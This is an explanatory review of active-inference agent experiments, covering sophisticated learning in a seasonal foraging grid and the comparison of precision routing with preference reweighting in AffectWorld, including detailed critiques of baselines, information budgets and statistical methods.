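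Nuijten and de Vries tested how much this matters in a maze where a cue showed which of two goals was rewarding, but visiting the cue left the agent in a random place. Planners that gave information no value did not seek it. Planners whose later actions could not depend on earlier outcomes were unable to use the information reliably. Sophisticated inference solved the maze, and so did their own method, which uses no search tree, so they conclude that the tree is not essential. The October agents have a term for information but plan with fixed lists of actions. In the reported runs, the August agents also planned with fixed lists but had no term for information.

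In sophisticated inference, the agent predicts how its beliefs about the world would change while keeping its model fixed. The Cape Town group's earlier algorithm, *sophisticated learning*, removes this restriction. In the 2025 revision of their paper, Hodson and colleagues describe two additions. The agent updates its Dirichlet counts inside every imagined branch, so it can predict what a course of action would teach it. It also applies *backward smoothing*, using later observations to revise its beliefs about earlier states. The score includes a *novelty* term, which favours plans expected to change the model.

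Hodson and colleagues set their foraging task with hidden seasons on a grid of ten by ten tiles, where the food, the water and the sleeping place each had a different location in each of four seasons. At every step, the season changed to the next one with probability 0.05. The agent could observe the season only from a hill in the centre of the grid, and the hill did not reveal where the resources were. The agent knew how the seasons changed but had to learn which tile held each resource in each season. It died if it went more than 20 steps without water, 22 without food or 25 without sleep, and an episode lasted at most 100 steps.

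If this agent finds food without knowing the season, the discovery is of limited use, since the food may be elsewhere next season. But if the hill is two steps away and the agent learns on arrival that it is winter, it can infer that it was also winter when it found the food, with a probability of about 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.90. It can then add most of the count to the winter map. A sophisticated-learning agent foresees this benefit and often goes straight to the hill after finding a resource. A sophisticated-inference agent visits the hill when it is too unsure of the season, but it does not foresee that the visit would also help it work out the season in which it found the resource.

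The group compared both algorithms with Bayes-adaptive reinforcement learning, which also simulates changes to its model but scores them only by the reward they are expected to bring. A fourth algorithm added a bonus for visiting tiles the agent had rarely been to. All four searched nine steps ahead. The table gives the estimated average survival in steps, from up to 2,000 runs per algorithm.

| Algorithm | Episode 20 | Episode 40 |
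|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated learning | 27.4 | 40.8 |
| Sophisticated inference | 24.8 | 37.7 |
| Bayes-adaptive reinforcement learning | 26.2 | 30.3 |
| The same with an exploration bonus | 24.9 | 27.6 |

At episode 40, sophisticated learning was 8 per cent ahead of sophisticated inference and 35 per cent ahead of plain Bayes-adaptive learning. The two active-inference algorithms eventually reached the same level, but sophisticated learning reached it 40 per cent faster. The exploration bonus hurt performance because it treated the hill like any other tile and sent the agent to many empty tiles.

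Valuing information also had drawbacks. In the first few episodes, the reinforcement learners survived slightly longer, probably because the other agents spent time on the hill before they knew enough to benefit. When Hodson and colleagues gave the agents a complete model, which left nothing to learn about where the resources were, Bayes-adaptive learning again did better than sophisticated inference. When they extended the time limits to 30 steps, all the agents at first ignored the hill and guessed the season, going to the hill only when more guessing could kill them.

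Hodson and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the environment to test the advantages they expected. They also compared the two active-inference algorithms on 15 randomly generated arrangements of resources, where the difference was smaller than in the chosen environment. At episode 40, agents using sophisticated learning survived 26.2 steps, against 25.0 for those using sophisticated inference, and by episode 110 there was no detectable difference. The benefit of sophisticated learning in these tests was mainly faster early learning.

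Because the algorithm learns by counts, it could also fail when the agent assigned a resource to the wrong season early on. The agent then went back to the wrong place and often died before it could gather evidence against its mistake. In one analysis, it learned all the locations for the first season but not the food location for the second or the sleeping place for the third. Backward smoothing did not always correct such errors.

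Tree search takes a lot of computation. A search four steps deep took 160,421 recursive calls without storing intermediate results. Storing them cut this to 257 but sometimes made the scores less accurate. The 2026 agents don't use the tree, the imagined learning or the novelty term. In the foraging paper, Grimbly and colleagues call the earlier algorithm complementary work that extends how an agent plans, while their own extends how it distributes its precision.

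## Shifting sensory precision to the most urgent need

The August agents get a reading for every need at every step, but the readings cannot all be highly precise at once because each agent has a fixed total of likelihood precision (κ) to divide among its four channels. Grimbly and colleagues set this total at 2.60. Their *uniform* agent gives each channel 0.65. Their *attentive* agent gives more to whichever need it believes is most urgent, a rule called *precision routing*, and the foraging paper tests whether this helps it survive.

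### The routing rule

At each step, the attentive agent does the following:

1. It estimates from its current beliefs how depleted each need is.
2. It picks the channel with the largest estimated deficit.
3. It sets κ to 0.90 for that channel and to 0.567 for each of the other three.

In the comparison paper, Grimbly and colleagues write the estimated deficit as E[(L − s)/L], where L is the need's full level, s is its present level, and E is the average over the agent's belief. The agent in the earlier example thinks its thirst level is 2 out of 5 with probability 0.80 and 3 with probability 0.20. The expected level is 2.2, so the thirst deficit is (5 − 2.2)/5 = 0.56. If the agent is sure that its hunger level is 4, its hunger deficit is only 0.20, so thirst gets the 0.90.

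The rule uses only the average of each belief, so it ignores how uncertain the agent is. An agent that is sure its thirst level is 1, but has no idea whether its hunger level is 2 or 5, still gives its extra precision to thirst, where it has little left to learn. The rule also ignores what is within reach. Solms and colleagues say a need's priority depends partly on opportunity, but the attentive agent would attend to thirst equally whether the water was next to it or on the far side of the grid.

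Grimbly and colleagues wrote the rule by hand. Whether an agent could learn it is a question they leave for later work.

### What κ does to a reading

The likelihood gives probability κ to the correct reading and shares the rest equally among the five wrong ones, so each wrong reading has probability (1 − κ)/5. For the channel with a κ of 0.90, the matrix is

| Reading | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
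|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.90 |

Suppose the agent assigns probability 1/6 to each level of its thirst and then reads 2. Because every level was equally likely beforehand, its new belief is the row for reading 2.

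| κ | Belief in level 2 after reading 2 | Belief in each other level | Odds of level 2 against any one other level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 (attended) | 0.90 | 0.02 | 45 to 1 |
| 0.65 (uniform) | 0.65 | 0.07 | 9.3 to 1 |
| 0.567 (unattended) | 0.567 | 0.087 | 6.5 to 1 |

An agent with a firmer belief moves less. In the earlier thirst example, a reading of 2 at κ = 0.65 raised the agent's belief in level 2 from 0.30 to 0.80. The same reading would have raised it to 0.95 at κ = 0.90 and to 0.74 at κ = 0.567.

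Because κ also governs the readings themselves, the simulated body starts giving the correct thirst reading 90 per cent of the time when the agent attends to thirst, and its hunger reading gets worse. The agent is like someone with one good thermometer who can carry it from room to room, rather than someone who decides to trust one of several fixed thermometers more than the others. Grimbly and colleagues describe it as a limited sensing capacity that the agent can direct at one channel at a time. (In October, they also tried a variant that changed only the agent's own model, and it too improved survival.)

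In statistics, precision usually means the inverse of a variance, but Grimbly and colleagues point out that their κ is a probability. When κ is 1/6, the agent gets no information, because its reading is a random guess among six possibilities. When κ is 1, the reading is fully informative.

Treating attention as precision is older than AffectWorld. Mirza, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *Introducing a Bayesian model of selective attention based on active inference*, simulated an agent that searched a visual scene under different instructions, such as to attend to colour or to shape. The instruction determined which features the agent's model treated as precise. The agent then expected little information from irrelevant features, so it did not look for them. The August foraging agents could not use precision to decide where to look, because the group had switched off the value of information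 in their planner. Precision could help them only by improving their readings and by affecting how they predicted the results of eating and drinking.

### Survival on the grid

For the main comparison, Grimbly and colleagues ran each agent on 11 layouts, with 32 random seeds per layout and 100 episodes per seed, or 35,200 episodes per agent. The survival rates below include the early episodes, when the agents had learned very little.

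| Layouts | Attentive agent | Uniform agent | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 layouts | 0.414 | 0.199 | 21.5 |
| All 12 layouts | 0.378 | 0.174 | 20 |
| 5 easy layouts | 0.696 | About 0.41 | 29 |

A planner that had the true model from the start survived about 66% of its episodes. Routing therefore closed nearly half the gap in survival between the uniform agent and this planner.

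The attentive agent's lead comes from the easy and medium layouts, since every agent scored zero on the far ones. The differences across the 11 layouts total about 237 points (11 × 21.5). Five easy layouts supply 145 of these (5 × 29), or about three fifths, and the medium layouts supply the rest. The attentive agent was ahead on five of the six easy layouts. On the sixth, both agents nearly always survived, and their survival rates differed by one point.

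Grimbly and colleagues left one easy layout out of the main comparison. It was the only one where the uniform agent failed when it had to learn its model but recovered when it had the true one. They chose this criterion after seeing the results. They call the exclusion conservative, arguing that including the layout would widen the gap. Their averages support this only for the ratio, which rises from 2.1 to 2.2 with the layout included, while the difference falls from 21.5 points to 20.

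The two sets of averages also cannot both come from the same runs if each layout has equal weight. The uniform agent's survival rates total 11 × 0.199 = 2.19 on 11 layouts but 12 × 0.174 = 2.09 on 12. Adding a layout cannot lower the total, since no survival rate is below zero. The group must have used different runs or a different way of averaging. The attentive agent leads by about 20 points in both sets, so the main result holds, but the discrepancy makes the smaller differences between panels hard to interpret.

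Grimbly and colleagues report a p-value of 0.0001 or less for the main comparison, which they calculated by resampling the 352 pairs of layout and seed. This treats the 32 runs on each layout as independent evidence, which is reasonable for testing whether the attentive agent does better on these particular layouts. But it overstates the evidence about layouts in general, because runs on the same layout share the same food, water and starting point. If the five easy layouts are the only independent cases, a two-sided test that flips the sign of each layout's difference cannot give a p-value below 2/32, or about 0.06, even if the attentive agent wins on all five. In October, Grimbly and colleagues resampled whole layouts instead.

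### Equal budgets with unequal information

Grimbly and colleagues call the comparison budget-matched because each agent's κ values add up to 2.60. But κ is a probability, so equal sums of κ do not carry equal amounts of information.

The standard measure is *mutual information*, the average amount by which a reading reduces uncertainty about the level. For a flat belief over six levels it is

I(κ) = log₂ 6 + κ log₂ κ + (1 − κ) log₂((1 − κ)/5)

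This gives 1.88 bits for a κ of 0.90, 0.84 bits for 0.65 and 0.59 bits for 0.567. Raising one channel from 0.65 to 0.90 gains 1.05 bits, and lowering another from 0.65 to 0.567 loses 0.25. The attentive agent raises one channel and lowers three, so it gains about 0.3 bits overall.

The inert channel increases the imbalance, because any precision an agent assigns to it is wasted. The uniform agent always assigns it 0.65, while the attentive agent normally assigns it 0.567. The table counts only the three real needs. Its information figures come from the formula above and are not reported by Grimbly and colleagues.

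| Agent | κ for the three real needs | Sum of κ | Information from one set of readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive, attending to a real need | 0.90, 0.567, 0.567 | 2.03 | 3.07 bits |
| Uniform | 0.65, 0.65, 0.65 | 1.95 | 2.51 bits |
| Reversed, attending to the inert channel | 0.567, 0.567, 0.567 | 1.70 | 1.77 bits |

Starting from flat beliefs, the attentive agent learns 22 per cent more about its body from each set of readings than the uniform agent. An agent in the middle of an episode already has a fair idea of its needs, so it learns less from each set, and the ratio between the two agents may differ. Still, some of the attentive agent's lead could come from having more information, whichever need the extra precision went to.

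Economists who study limited attention usually limit information directly. *Rational Inattention* (Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt, 2021) reviews a literature that began with Christopher Sims, whose 2003 model put a hard limit on mutual information. If the attentive agent were limited to the same mutual information as the uniform agent, with its unattended needs at 0.567, its κ for the most urgent need could be only about 0.78. In that literature, people also attend more to whatever they are less certain about, as long as it matters to them, whereas the routing rule depends only on the size of the deficit.

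### What the reversed agent attends to

The *reversed* agent uses the same four values of κ as the attentive agent but gives the 0.90 to the channel with the smallest deficit. Grimbly and colleagues included it to show that uneven precision is not enough and that it matters which channels get the higher values. The reversed agent did worse than the uniform agent across the 11 layouts (uncorrected p = 0.004). On the five easy layouts, the 95 per cent interval for its survival was 0.24 to 0.38, compared with 0.33 to 0.48 for the uniform agent and 0.63 to 0.76 for the attentive one.

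But the inert channel's deficit is always zero, and no real need can have a smaller one. The reversed agent can therefore attend to a real need only when that need's deficit is also zero and the program breaks the tie in that need's favour. The deficit for hunger is zero just after a meal, and the deficit for oxygen is zero for most of an episode.

In one of the group's analyses, the reversed agent's hunger channel had an average κ of 0.586. Since κ is always either 0.567 or 0.90, hunger must have received the higher value about 6 per cent of the time. The rest of the time, the extra precision went elsewhere, probably to the inert channel or to the oxygen channel when oxygen was already full.

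So the reversed agent is closer to one that has lost some of its ability to sense hunger and thirst, the only two needs that can kill it. An agent with truly reversed priorities would monitor its hunger while dying of thirst. The reversed agent's poor survival is good evidence that precise readings of those two needs are valuable, but weaker evidence that an agent should follow the most urgent one.

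A fixed rule that always attends to hunger is a better test of that. An agent following it has the same values of κ as the attentive agent and, starting from flat beliefs, gets the same 3.07 bits about its real needs. The two differ only in where and when they apply the precision. The attentive agent led a fixed rule by 23.5 percentage points where the most urgent need kept changing, and Grimbly and colleagues attribute the lead to that change. The lead should shrink in a world where hunger is nearly always the most urgent need, because both agents would then usually attend to hunger.

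Following urgency could misdirect sensory precision if the agent's beliefs about its body were badly wrong, a risk that Grimbly and colleagues acknowledge but did not test. For example, an agent that wrongly believes it is not thirsty would sense its thirst less precisely, making the mistake harder to discover. In AffectWorld, such a mistake would rarely last long, because even an unattended reading favours the true level by 6.5 to 1 over any other, and the agent knows how fast its needs grow. An agent with worse sensors or a less predictable body could take longer to correct it.

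### When food turns to poison

Grimbly and colleagues let tiles change in only one August experiment. Each time the agent stepped onto a food tile, the tile had a fixed probability of turning to poison. If it did, the agent consumed the poison on that step, and the tile stayed poisonous until the end of the episode. They ran three layouts with eight seeds and 50 episodes each, at three poisoning probabilities from 0.02 to 0.10.

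| Chance of poisoning | Attentive agent | Uniform agent | Difference in percentage points | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.557 | 0.222 | 34 | Below 0.001 |
| Middle value | 0.265 | 0.142 | 12 | 0.002 |
| 0.10 | 0.084 | 0.043 | 4 | 0.041 |

The attentive agent survived roughly twice as often as the uniform agent at every setting, but the difference in percentage points almost disappeared as tiles became more likely to turn dangerous. This is expected because sensing hunger more precisely doesn't help an agent predict which tile is about to become dangerous. An agent needs about a dozen meals to last 60 steps. If it always ate from the same tile, the chance of that tile staying good for 12 meals would be 78 per cent (0.98¹²) at the lowest setting and 28 per cent (0.90¹²) at the highest.

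Grimbly and colleagues conclude that the signal for prioritising needs still works when the map changes, but that the uniform agent cannot cope with such changes. This overstates the contrast at the highest setting, where the attentive agent died in more than nine out of ten episodes. Foraging more often may have counted against the attentive agent, because stepping onto more food tiles raises the risk of poisoning.

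### Does the attended need teach the agent faster?

In the abstract of the foraging paper, Grimbly and colleagues report that the attended channel "learns its own dynamics about twice as fast". In the main text, they report 2.4 times for hunger. The word "dynamics" is misleading, because the agents learn only what their readings mean, not how their needs change.

The claim about speed is also weakly supported. In the supplement, the group reports that the attentive agent's hunger model was already more accurate in the first episode, at 0.48 against 0.25 for the uniform agent, and that both agents came close to their final accuracy within about five episodes. They now describe this as a difference in level rather than speed. The results for thirst weaken the claim further. Late in learning, thirst received the 0.90 in 49 per cent of steps and hunger in 33 per cent, yet the two agents learned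 about thirst equally well.

Higher accuracy partly results from how accuracy is measured. In the comparison paper, Grimbly and colleagues define the quality of a learned model as the probability it gives to the correct reading, averaged over the need levels. If the August measure is the same, an agent that learned perfectly from readings that were right 65 per cent of the time would score 0.65, and one whose readings were right 90 per cent of the time would score 0.90. The second agent would score higher because its bodily readings were more reliable, even though both learned equally well.

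Grimbly and colleagues compared the agents after equal numbers of hunger observations, up to 750, in case the attentive agent did better only because it lived longer and saw more readings. The last column below gives accuracy divided by average κ, a rough measure of how much of the available accuracy each agent reached.

| Agent | Average κ for hunger | Accuracy of hunger model | Accuracy divided by κ |
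|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 0.749 | 0.629 | 0.84 |
| Uniform | 0.650 | 0.299 | 0.46 |
| Reversed | 0.586 | 0.524 | 0.89 |

More data therefore doesn't fully explain the attentive agent's lead over the uniform agent. The reversed agent had the least precise hunger readings of the three, yet it still learned far more from them than the uniform agent did. In the main text, the group attributes faster learning to a higher κ, which sharpens each update to the agent's counts. That cannot explain why the reversed agent beat the uniform agent by 22 points despite having a lower κ. The group also suggests that any uneven allocation speeds up learning somewhat, but this describes the result without giving a mechanism for it.

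Unvisited need levels could contribute, because their accuracy stays at the starting value of 0.17 and lowers the average. The uniform agent may also differ from the other two in something besides how it allocates precision, and some of the other August results support this possibility.

### How precision enters the plan

The attentive agent uses its sharpened likelihood both to interpret readings and to predict the readings that each plan would produce. To separate these effects, Grimbly and colleagues withheld the sharpened likelihood from the planner only. The agent still had better readings and better beliefs about its most urgent need. With the usual starting counts, its survival fell by about 20 percentage points, roughly half of its advantage.

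The August planner places no value on information, but it still benefits from expecting more reliable thirst readings in the future. It scores plans only by how desirable their predicted readings are. When a need's readings are less reliable, the predictions for a good plan and a bad plan are more alike, so that need counts less in the choice. Under the likelihood matrix, a plan's expected benefit to any one need is multiplied by κ − (1 − κ)/5, apart from a constant that is the same for every plan. This factor is 0.88 for an attended need, 0.58 for a need of the uniform agent and 0.48 for an unattended need.

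Suppose two agents have the same preferences and the same beliefs about their bodies. For each, drinking would improve thirst by 2 units of preference, and eating would improve hunger by 2.5. The uniform agent values drinking at 2 × 0.58 = 1.16 and eating at 2.5 × 0.58 = 1.45, so it favours food. The agent that attends to thirst values drinking at 2 × 0.88 = 1.76 and eating at 2.5 × 0.48 = 1.20, so it favours water. If these are the only two plans, attending to thirst raises the probability of drinking from 43 to 64 per cent at the policy precision of 1 used in these runs.

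In this planner, shifting precision to thirst has the same effect as making thirst matter 1.8 times as much as the other needs. Grimbly and colleagues present routing as a way of prioritising needs through sensing, which is true of half of it, but in the August agents the other half works just as a change in preferences would. The equivalence is exact only because these agents placed no value on information.

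The same factor probably explains the most dramatic result in the paper. With starting counts of 10 instead of 0.1, experience barely changed the agent's model. Under this setting, the attentive agent survived 0.905 of its later episodes, but only 0.023 without the sharpened likelihood in its planner. The planner would then presumably have to use the learned likelihood, which would remain almost flat with such rigid counts. If the likelihood were completely flat, κ would be 1/6 and the factor would be zero, so the planner would predict the same need readings whether the agent ate, drank or did nothing. The survival figures come only from episodes 10 to 20, on three easy layouts with eight seeds each.

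### Was the uniform agent a fair baseline?

With the same rigid counts, the uniform agent never survived, while the reversed agent survived 49.2% of its episodes. Precision is hard to credit for this difference. The uniform agent's κ of 0.65 should have given it better readings of hunger and thirst than the reversed agent, and a larger factor in its planner (0.58 against 0.48). Its survival rate of zero looks much closer to that of the agent whose planner had no sharpened likelihood.

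A test of different budgets gives a clearer sign of the same problem. Grimbly and colleagues varied the total precision from 1.5 to 4.0 and found that the attentive agent did better than the uniform agent at every value they tried. At a total of 4.0, each of the uniform agent's four channels has a κ of 1, so all its readings are perfect. The attentive agent's rule still gives the most urgent need 0.90, while the program caps the other channels at 1. The attentive agent therefore read its most urgent need less accurately than the uniform agent did, and read nothing else more accurately, so better-directed sensing cannot explain why it still survived more often.

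Grimbly and colleagues note in the supplement that the uniform agent in this test used "the paper's original baseline implementation" and that the two agents did not have matched architectures. They do not extend this warning to the main result, but the wording suggests that the uniform agent there came from the same code. If so, some unknown part of the 21.5-point lead comes from differences between the two programs. This problem does not affect the comparison between the attentive and reversed agents, which behave identically when the attended κ is 0.65, as they should, and diverge as it increases.

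The October experiment is a better guide to whether routing works. Grimbly and colleagues used one architecture for all their agents and removed the inert channel, leaving a budget of 1.95. The routing agent gave 0.90 to the most urgent need and 0.525 to each of the other two. On the 72 additional layouts, routing increased survival by about 9 to 18 steps out of 120 (95 per cent interval, 0.076 to 0.147 of an episode), averaged over agents with and without adjustable preferences. The routing agent still received more information, about 13 per cent more if each need had six equally likely levels, so the result does not show how much of the benefit comes from following urgency and how much from better readings overall.

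## Changing what the agent wants instead of what it senses

A thirsty agent can prioritise thirst by wanting water more, without sensing its thirst more sharply. In the foraging paper, Grimbly and colleagues called precision routing "one sufficient implementation" of prioritising needs, and said the natural next experiment was to test it against changed preferences. They ran that test for the comparison paper, using a rule they call *preference reweighting*. The rule makes food more desirable the hungrier the agent believes it is, and water more desirable the thirstier it believes it is, without changing its sensing.

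### The rule and two examples

At each step, the program works out one deficit for hunger and one for thirst:

deficit = 15 − expected level

The agent's score for seeing food on its current tile equals its hunger deficit, and its score for seeing water equals its thirst deficit. An empty tile scores −1. If either deficit exceeds 14, the program treats that need as critical and scores both empty tiles and the other resource at −500.

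An agent with an expected hunger level of 8 and an expected thirst level of 3 is far more thirsty than hungry. The table shows its scores and those of an agent whose expected thirst level has dropped to 0.6.

| Expected levels | Hunger deficit | Thirst deficit | Score for food | Score for water | Score for an empty tile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunger 8, thirst 3 | 7 | 12 | 7 | 12 | −1 |
| Hunger 8, thirst 0.6 | 7 | 14.4 | −500 | 14.4 | −500 |

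The scores in C are logarithmic, so a lead of 5 means the first agent prefers seeing water to seeing food by a factor of e⁵, or about 148. The second agent loses roughly 500 points for every step it spends anywhere but on water, so it takes whichever plan gets it there soonest. But if the water is more than three moves away, none of its three-step plans reaches it. All the plans then incur the same penalty, so the penalty doesn't help the agent choose between them.

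The critical case should be rare. A living agent's thirst level is at least 1, so its expected level can fall below 1 only if it assigns some probability to level 0, where it would be dead. If both needs became critical at once, food, water and empty tiles would all score −500. Poison has a fixed score of −4, so the agent would then prefer it to everything else on the grid. The October grid has no poison, and Grimbly and colleagues report that the two needs never became critical together in their runs.

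The constant of 15 also leaves a fully fed and quenched agent with deficits of 5, because hunger and thirst have only ten levels in the main experiments. This surplus cancels out when the agent compares food with water, but it makes both more attractive than bare ground. Even when it can drink no more, the agent prefers a water tile to an empty one by 6 points, although it loses oxygen on the water. The constant would suit a body with fifteen levels, like the one in a supplementary run, because a fully met need would then have a deficit of zero.

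Rewriting preferences at every step is compatible with standard active inference if the preferences about the body stay fixed and only those about the means of looking after it change. Da Costa and colleagues describe the preferences essential to survival, such as a body temperature of around 37 °C, as innate and never updated. A person's preferred blood sugar can stay the same all day while bread becomes more and less appealing.

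### Why the rule cannot target oxygen

An agent recovers oxygen just by being on land. The grid has no air tile whose score the program could raise, so preference reweighting can't directly make breathing more important. It can protect the agent's oxygen only if it happens to favour plans that leave or avoid water. Precision routing doesn't have this problem, because the program can give the oxygen channel a κ of 0.90 like any other.

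The gap matters in the difficult moment described earlier, when an agent beside the water has levels of 7 for hunger, 2 for thirst and 2 for oxygen. It drowns if it drinks at once and survives only if it first waits one step on land. Preference reweighting gives water a score of 13 and bare ground a score of −1, which favours the water by 14 points. The agent will wait only if its other preferences, such as those about oxygen readings, outweigh that difference.

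Grimbly and colleagues therefore describe their experiment as a comparison of their own implementations of two rules. A fairer comparison would need a form of oxygen the agent could go and get, or preferences that applied directly to the body's readings.

### Survival with one rule, both or neither

The experiment used four agents with the same architecture. One had uniform precision and fixed preferences, one used precision routing, one used preference reweighting and one used both. Each ran on the eleven original layouts with eight random seeds, for 20 episodes of up to 120 steps.

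| Agent | Share of the episode survived | Steps out of 120 | Difference from uniform | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.56 | 67 | | |
| Preference reweighting | 0.67 | 80 | About +0.11 | −0.06 to +0.27 |
| Precision routing | 0.83 | 100 | +0.27 | +0.12 to +0.44 |
| Both | 0.94 | 113 | About +0.38 | +0.18 to +0.56 |

The gains for precision and for the combination remained statistically significant after Grimbly and colleagues corrected for making three comparisons. The result for preference alone is inconclusive because its interval includes both a modest loss and a large gain, and a separate test did not show that the effect was negligible.

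On these layouts, the combined effect of 0.38 is the sum of the two separate effects, 0.11 and 0.27. However, the combined agent already survived 94 per cent of the episode, so the rules had little room to reinforce each other.

### Does precision routing work through sensing?

Grimbly and colleagues also tested a belief-only variant of precision routing, in which the readings for every need stayed correct 65 per cent of the time. In the agent's model, the most urgent need's readings were still 90 per cent reliable and the others 52.5 per cent reliable. An agent attending to thirst was therefore overconfident in its thirst readings, expecting one in ten to be wrong when about one in three was.

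This agent nevertheless survived for 0.33 more of the episode than the uniform agent on the six layouts where the group tried it. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.27 for full routing, which comes from all eleven layouts. None of the agent's sensors had improved, so the benefit must have come from how it used the readings.

Firmer beliefs late in a run seem unlikely to be the main reason the agent lived 32 steps longer. The group measured uncertainty as the entropy of the agent's beliefs about its needs, averaged over the second half of the episodes. Full precision routing lowered it by 0.00137 nats (interval 0.00084 to 0.00195). For comparison, an agent with no idea which of eleven thirst levels it was at would have an entropy of 2.40 nats. The reduction is statistically clear but tiny, which makes sense for an agent that can track its needs by counting steps.

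The planner is a better candidate. The calculation used earlier for the August agents gives a factor of 0.88 for a need with a κ of 0.90 and 0.43 for one with a κ of 0.525. The most urgent need therefore counts about twice as much as the others in the part of the score that concerns preferred readings. The October agents also value information, so this isn't exactly the same as changing their preferences, but it pushes their choices in the same way.

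An August result supports this explanation. Grimbly and colleagues gave the sharpened likelihood to the planner but withheld it from the part of the agent that interprets readings. On the five easy layouts, this agent survived 86.5 per cent of its episodes, compared with 69.6 per cent for the full attentive agent. The sample was smaller and the intervals overlapped, so Grimbly and colleagues do not claim that it did better, but it did at least as well without the perceptual half of the mechanism.

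So precision routing may help mainly by changing what the agent pursues, which is what preference reweighting was meant to do. Settling this would require varying the actual noise in the body's readings separately from the noise the agent assumes, as Grimbly and colleagues suggest.

### What survival leaves out

Two agents can live equally long with very different margins of safety. Grimbly and colleagues measured this margin as *headroom*, the distance between the most endangered need and its lethal limit, as a fraction of that need's range. They calculated it from the needs' true levels, so an agent could not raise its score just by perceiving its body more clearly.

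On the original layouts, preference reweighting raised average headroom by 0.05, or half a level on a ten-level need. Both rules together raised it by 0.11. Precision routing alone kept agents alive for longer but changed average headroom by only 0.01, with an interval that included zero. Both rules reduced the time agents spent with two needs near their limits at once, from about 2 per cent of steps to less than 0.1 per cent, though the group gives no interval for this.

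The division is less clear on the 72 additional layouts, where preference reweighting made agents slightly less certain about their bodies and precision routing slightly lowered their headroom. Headroom may have fallen partly because the agents lived longer. Every episode starts with full needs, so an agent that dies after ten steps is well supplied for much of its life, while one that survives longer has to live on what it can find.

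### How preferences change learning

Preferences do not appear in the learning rule, but they affect where an agent goes, and that determines which need levels it experiences.

Suppose one agent lets its thirst vary across all ten levels it can survive. It learns each level well enough to give the correct reading a probability of 0.62. A second agent drinks early, so it experiences only the top six levels. With more practice at each, it reaches 0.65 on those six, but the other four stay at the starting value of 0.17. Averaged over all ten levels, the first agent's model scores 0.62 and the second's only 0.46, even though the second agent has learned its six levels better than the first has.

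Grimbly and colleagues found a milder version of this in a longer run, with 30 episodes of 150 steps and needs that ranged up to 15. The table compares preference reweighting with the uniform agent.

| Measure | Effect of preference reweighting (95 per cent interval) |
|---|---|
| Share of need levels visited | Fell by 0.068 to 0.123 |
| Model quality over all levels | Fell by 0.021 to 0.040 |
| Model quality over visited levels | Rose by 0.002 to 0.015 |

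Narrower experience is enough to explain the drop in overall quality. An unvisited level scores up to 0.48 less than a well-learned one, so leaving 7 to 12 per cent of the levels unvisited should lower overall quality by roughly 0.03 to 0.06. The observed drop is a little smaller, perhaps because the uniform agent had not learned its rarely visited levels well either.

This narrowing is partly a sign of success. An agent that never gets desperately thirsty has no chance to learn what readings desperate thirst produces. That gap could hurt the agent if it moved somewhere with less water, but each run kept it on a single layout, so the experiments cannot measure the harm. Precision routing showed no comparable drop in overall quality, although that comparison uses an earlier run with only three layouts.

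Other researchers had already found that preferences can alter learning. In *Structure learning enhances concept formation in synthetic Active Inference agents*, Neacsu, Mirza and colleagues (2022) simulated agents that searched for a reward in sixteen types of room and had to learn which room was which. An agent with a reward preference of 0.5 collected less reward than one with a preference of 3, but learned more about the rooms. They ran only one agent at each preference strength, so this is more an illustration than a measurement. In *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) compared four ways of specifying an agent's goals in a grid-world navigation task. Agents given intermediate goals on the way to the final one performed best overall, but learned less about how their actions changed the world.

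The cause is probably different in the Cape Town agents. Neacsu and colleagues explain that a weaker desire for reward leaves more room for curiosity. *Computational mechanisms of curiosity and goal-directed exploration* separates curiosity about the current state of the world from curiosity about the rules governing it. The second kind gives an agent a reason to try an option when it is unsure of the odds, but not when it is already certain that the option pays out half the time. The October agents have only the first kind, so they had no drive to improve their body model that a strong preference could weaken. They learned less about extreme need levels only because they spent less time at them.

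### The test on 72 new layouts

Comparing their eleven layouts after the fact, Grimbly and colleagues noticed that preference reweighting alone had raised survival by 0.36 on the five where the uniform agent did worst and lowered it by 0.11 on the other six. They suggested that the rule overcommits an agent to one need, which helps an agent that is failing but harms one that is coping.

The loss on the easier layouts persisted across a hundredfold range of critical penalties, with the threshold removed, and with new random seeds. If living agents rarely reach the threshold, changing the penalty or removing the threshold would have had little effect. All the checks reused the same eleven layouts, so none could rule out that the pattern was peculiar to those layouts.

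The 72 additional layouts provided that check. Before looking at any results, the group fixed its main question, which was whether preference reweighting improves survival on the hardest 24. For each layout, they averaged the effect of the rule with and without precision routing:

effect = ½ × [(preference only − neither) + (both − precision only)]

where each term is the average survival of an agent with those rules.

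| Layouts | Effect of preference reweighting | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hard third (main test) | −0.008 | −0.025 to +0.016 |
| Middle third | +0.059 | +0.003 to +0.122 |
| Easy third | +0.190 | +0.128 to +0.257 |
| All 72 | +0.080 | +0.046 to +0.118 |

The predicted benefit on hard layouts did not appear. The interval runs from a loss of three steps to a gain of two, which rules out a gain close to the 43 steps seen on the five original layouts. If anything, the rule helped most where the uniform agent did best, but the group did not correct for multiple comparisons across the separate thirds and found no steady relation between benefit and difficulty. The group now applies the overcommitment explanation only to the original layouts.

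The tied scores in the difficulty ranking suggest why the main test's results were so flat. On the 51 tied layouts, the uniform agent lasted only the ten steps that a full start allows. To rank the layouts, the group ran four seeds of 20 episodes on each. If the ten-step figure is an average over all 80 episodes, the agent must have died at about step ten nearly every time, and practice did not help.

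The October agents know where the food and water are, so ignorance of the map cannot explain this, but the planner's short horizon might. An agent can eat from a nearby food tile while the water is four moves away, and never find a three-step plan that includes a drink. It then dies of thirst at step ten. Reweighting its preferences can't save it, because raising the score for water doesn't change the choice between plans that never reach water.

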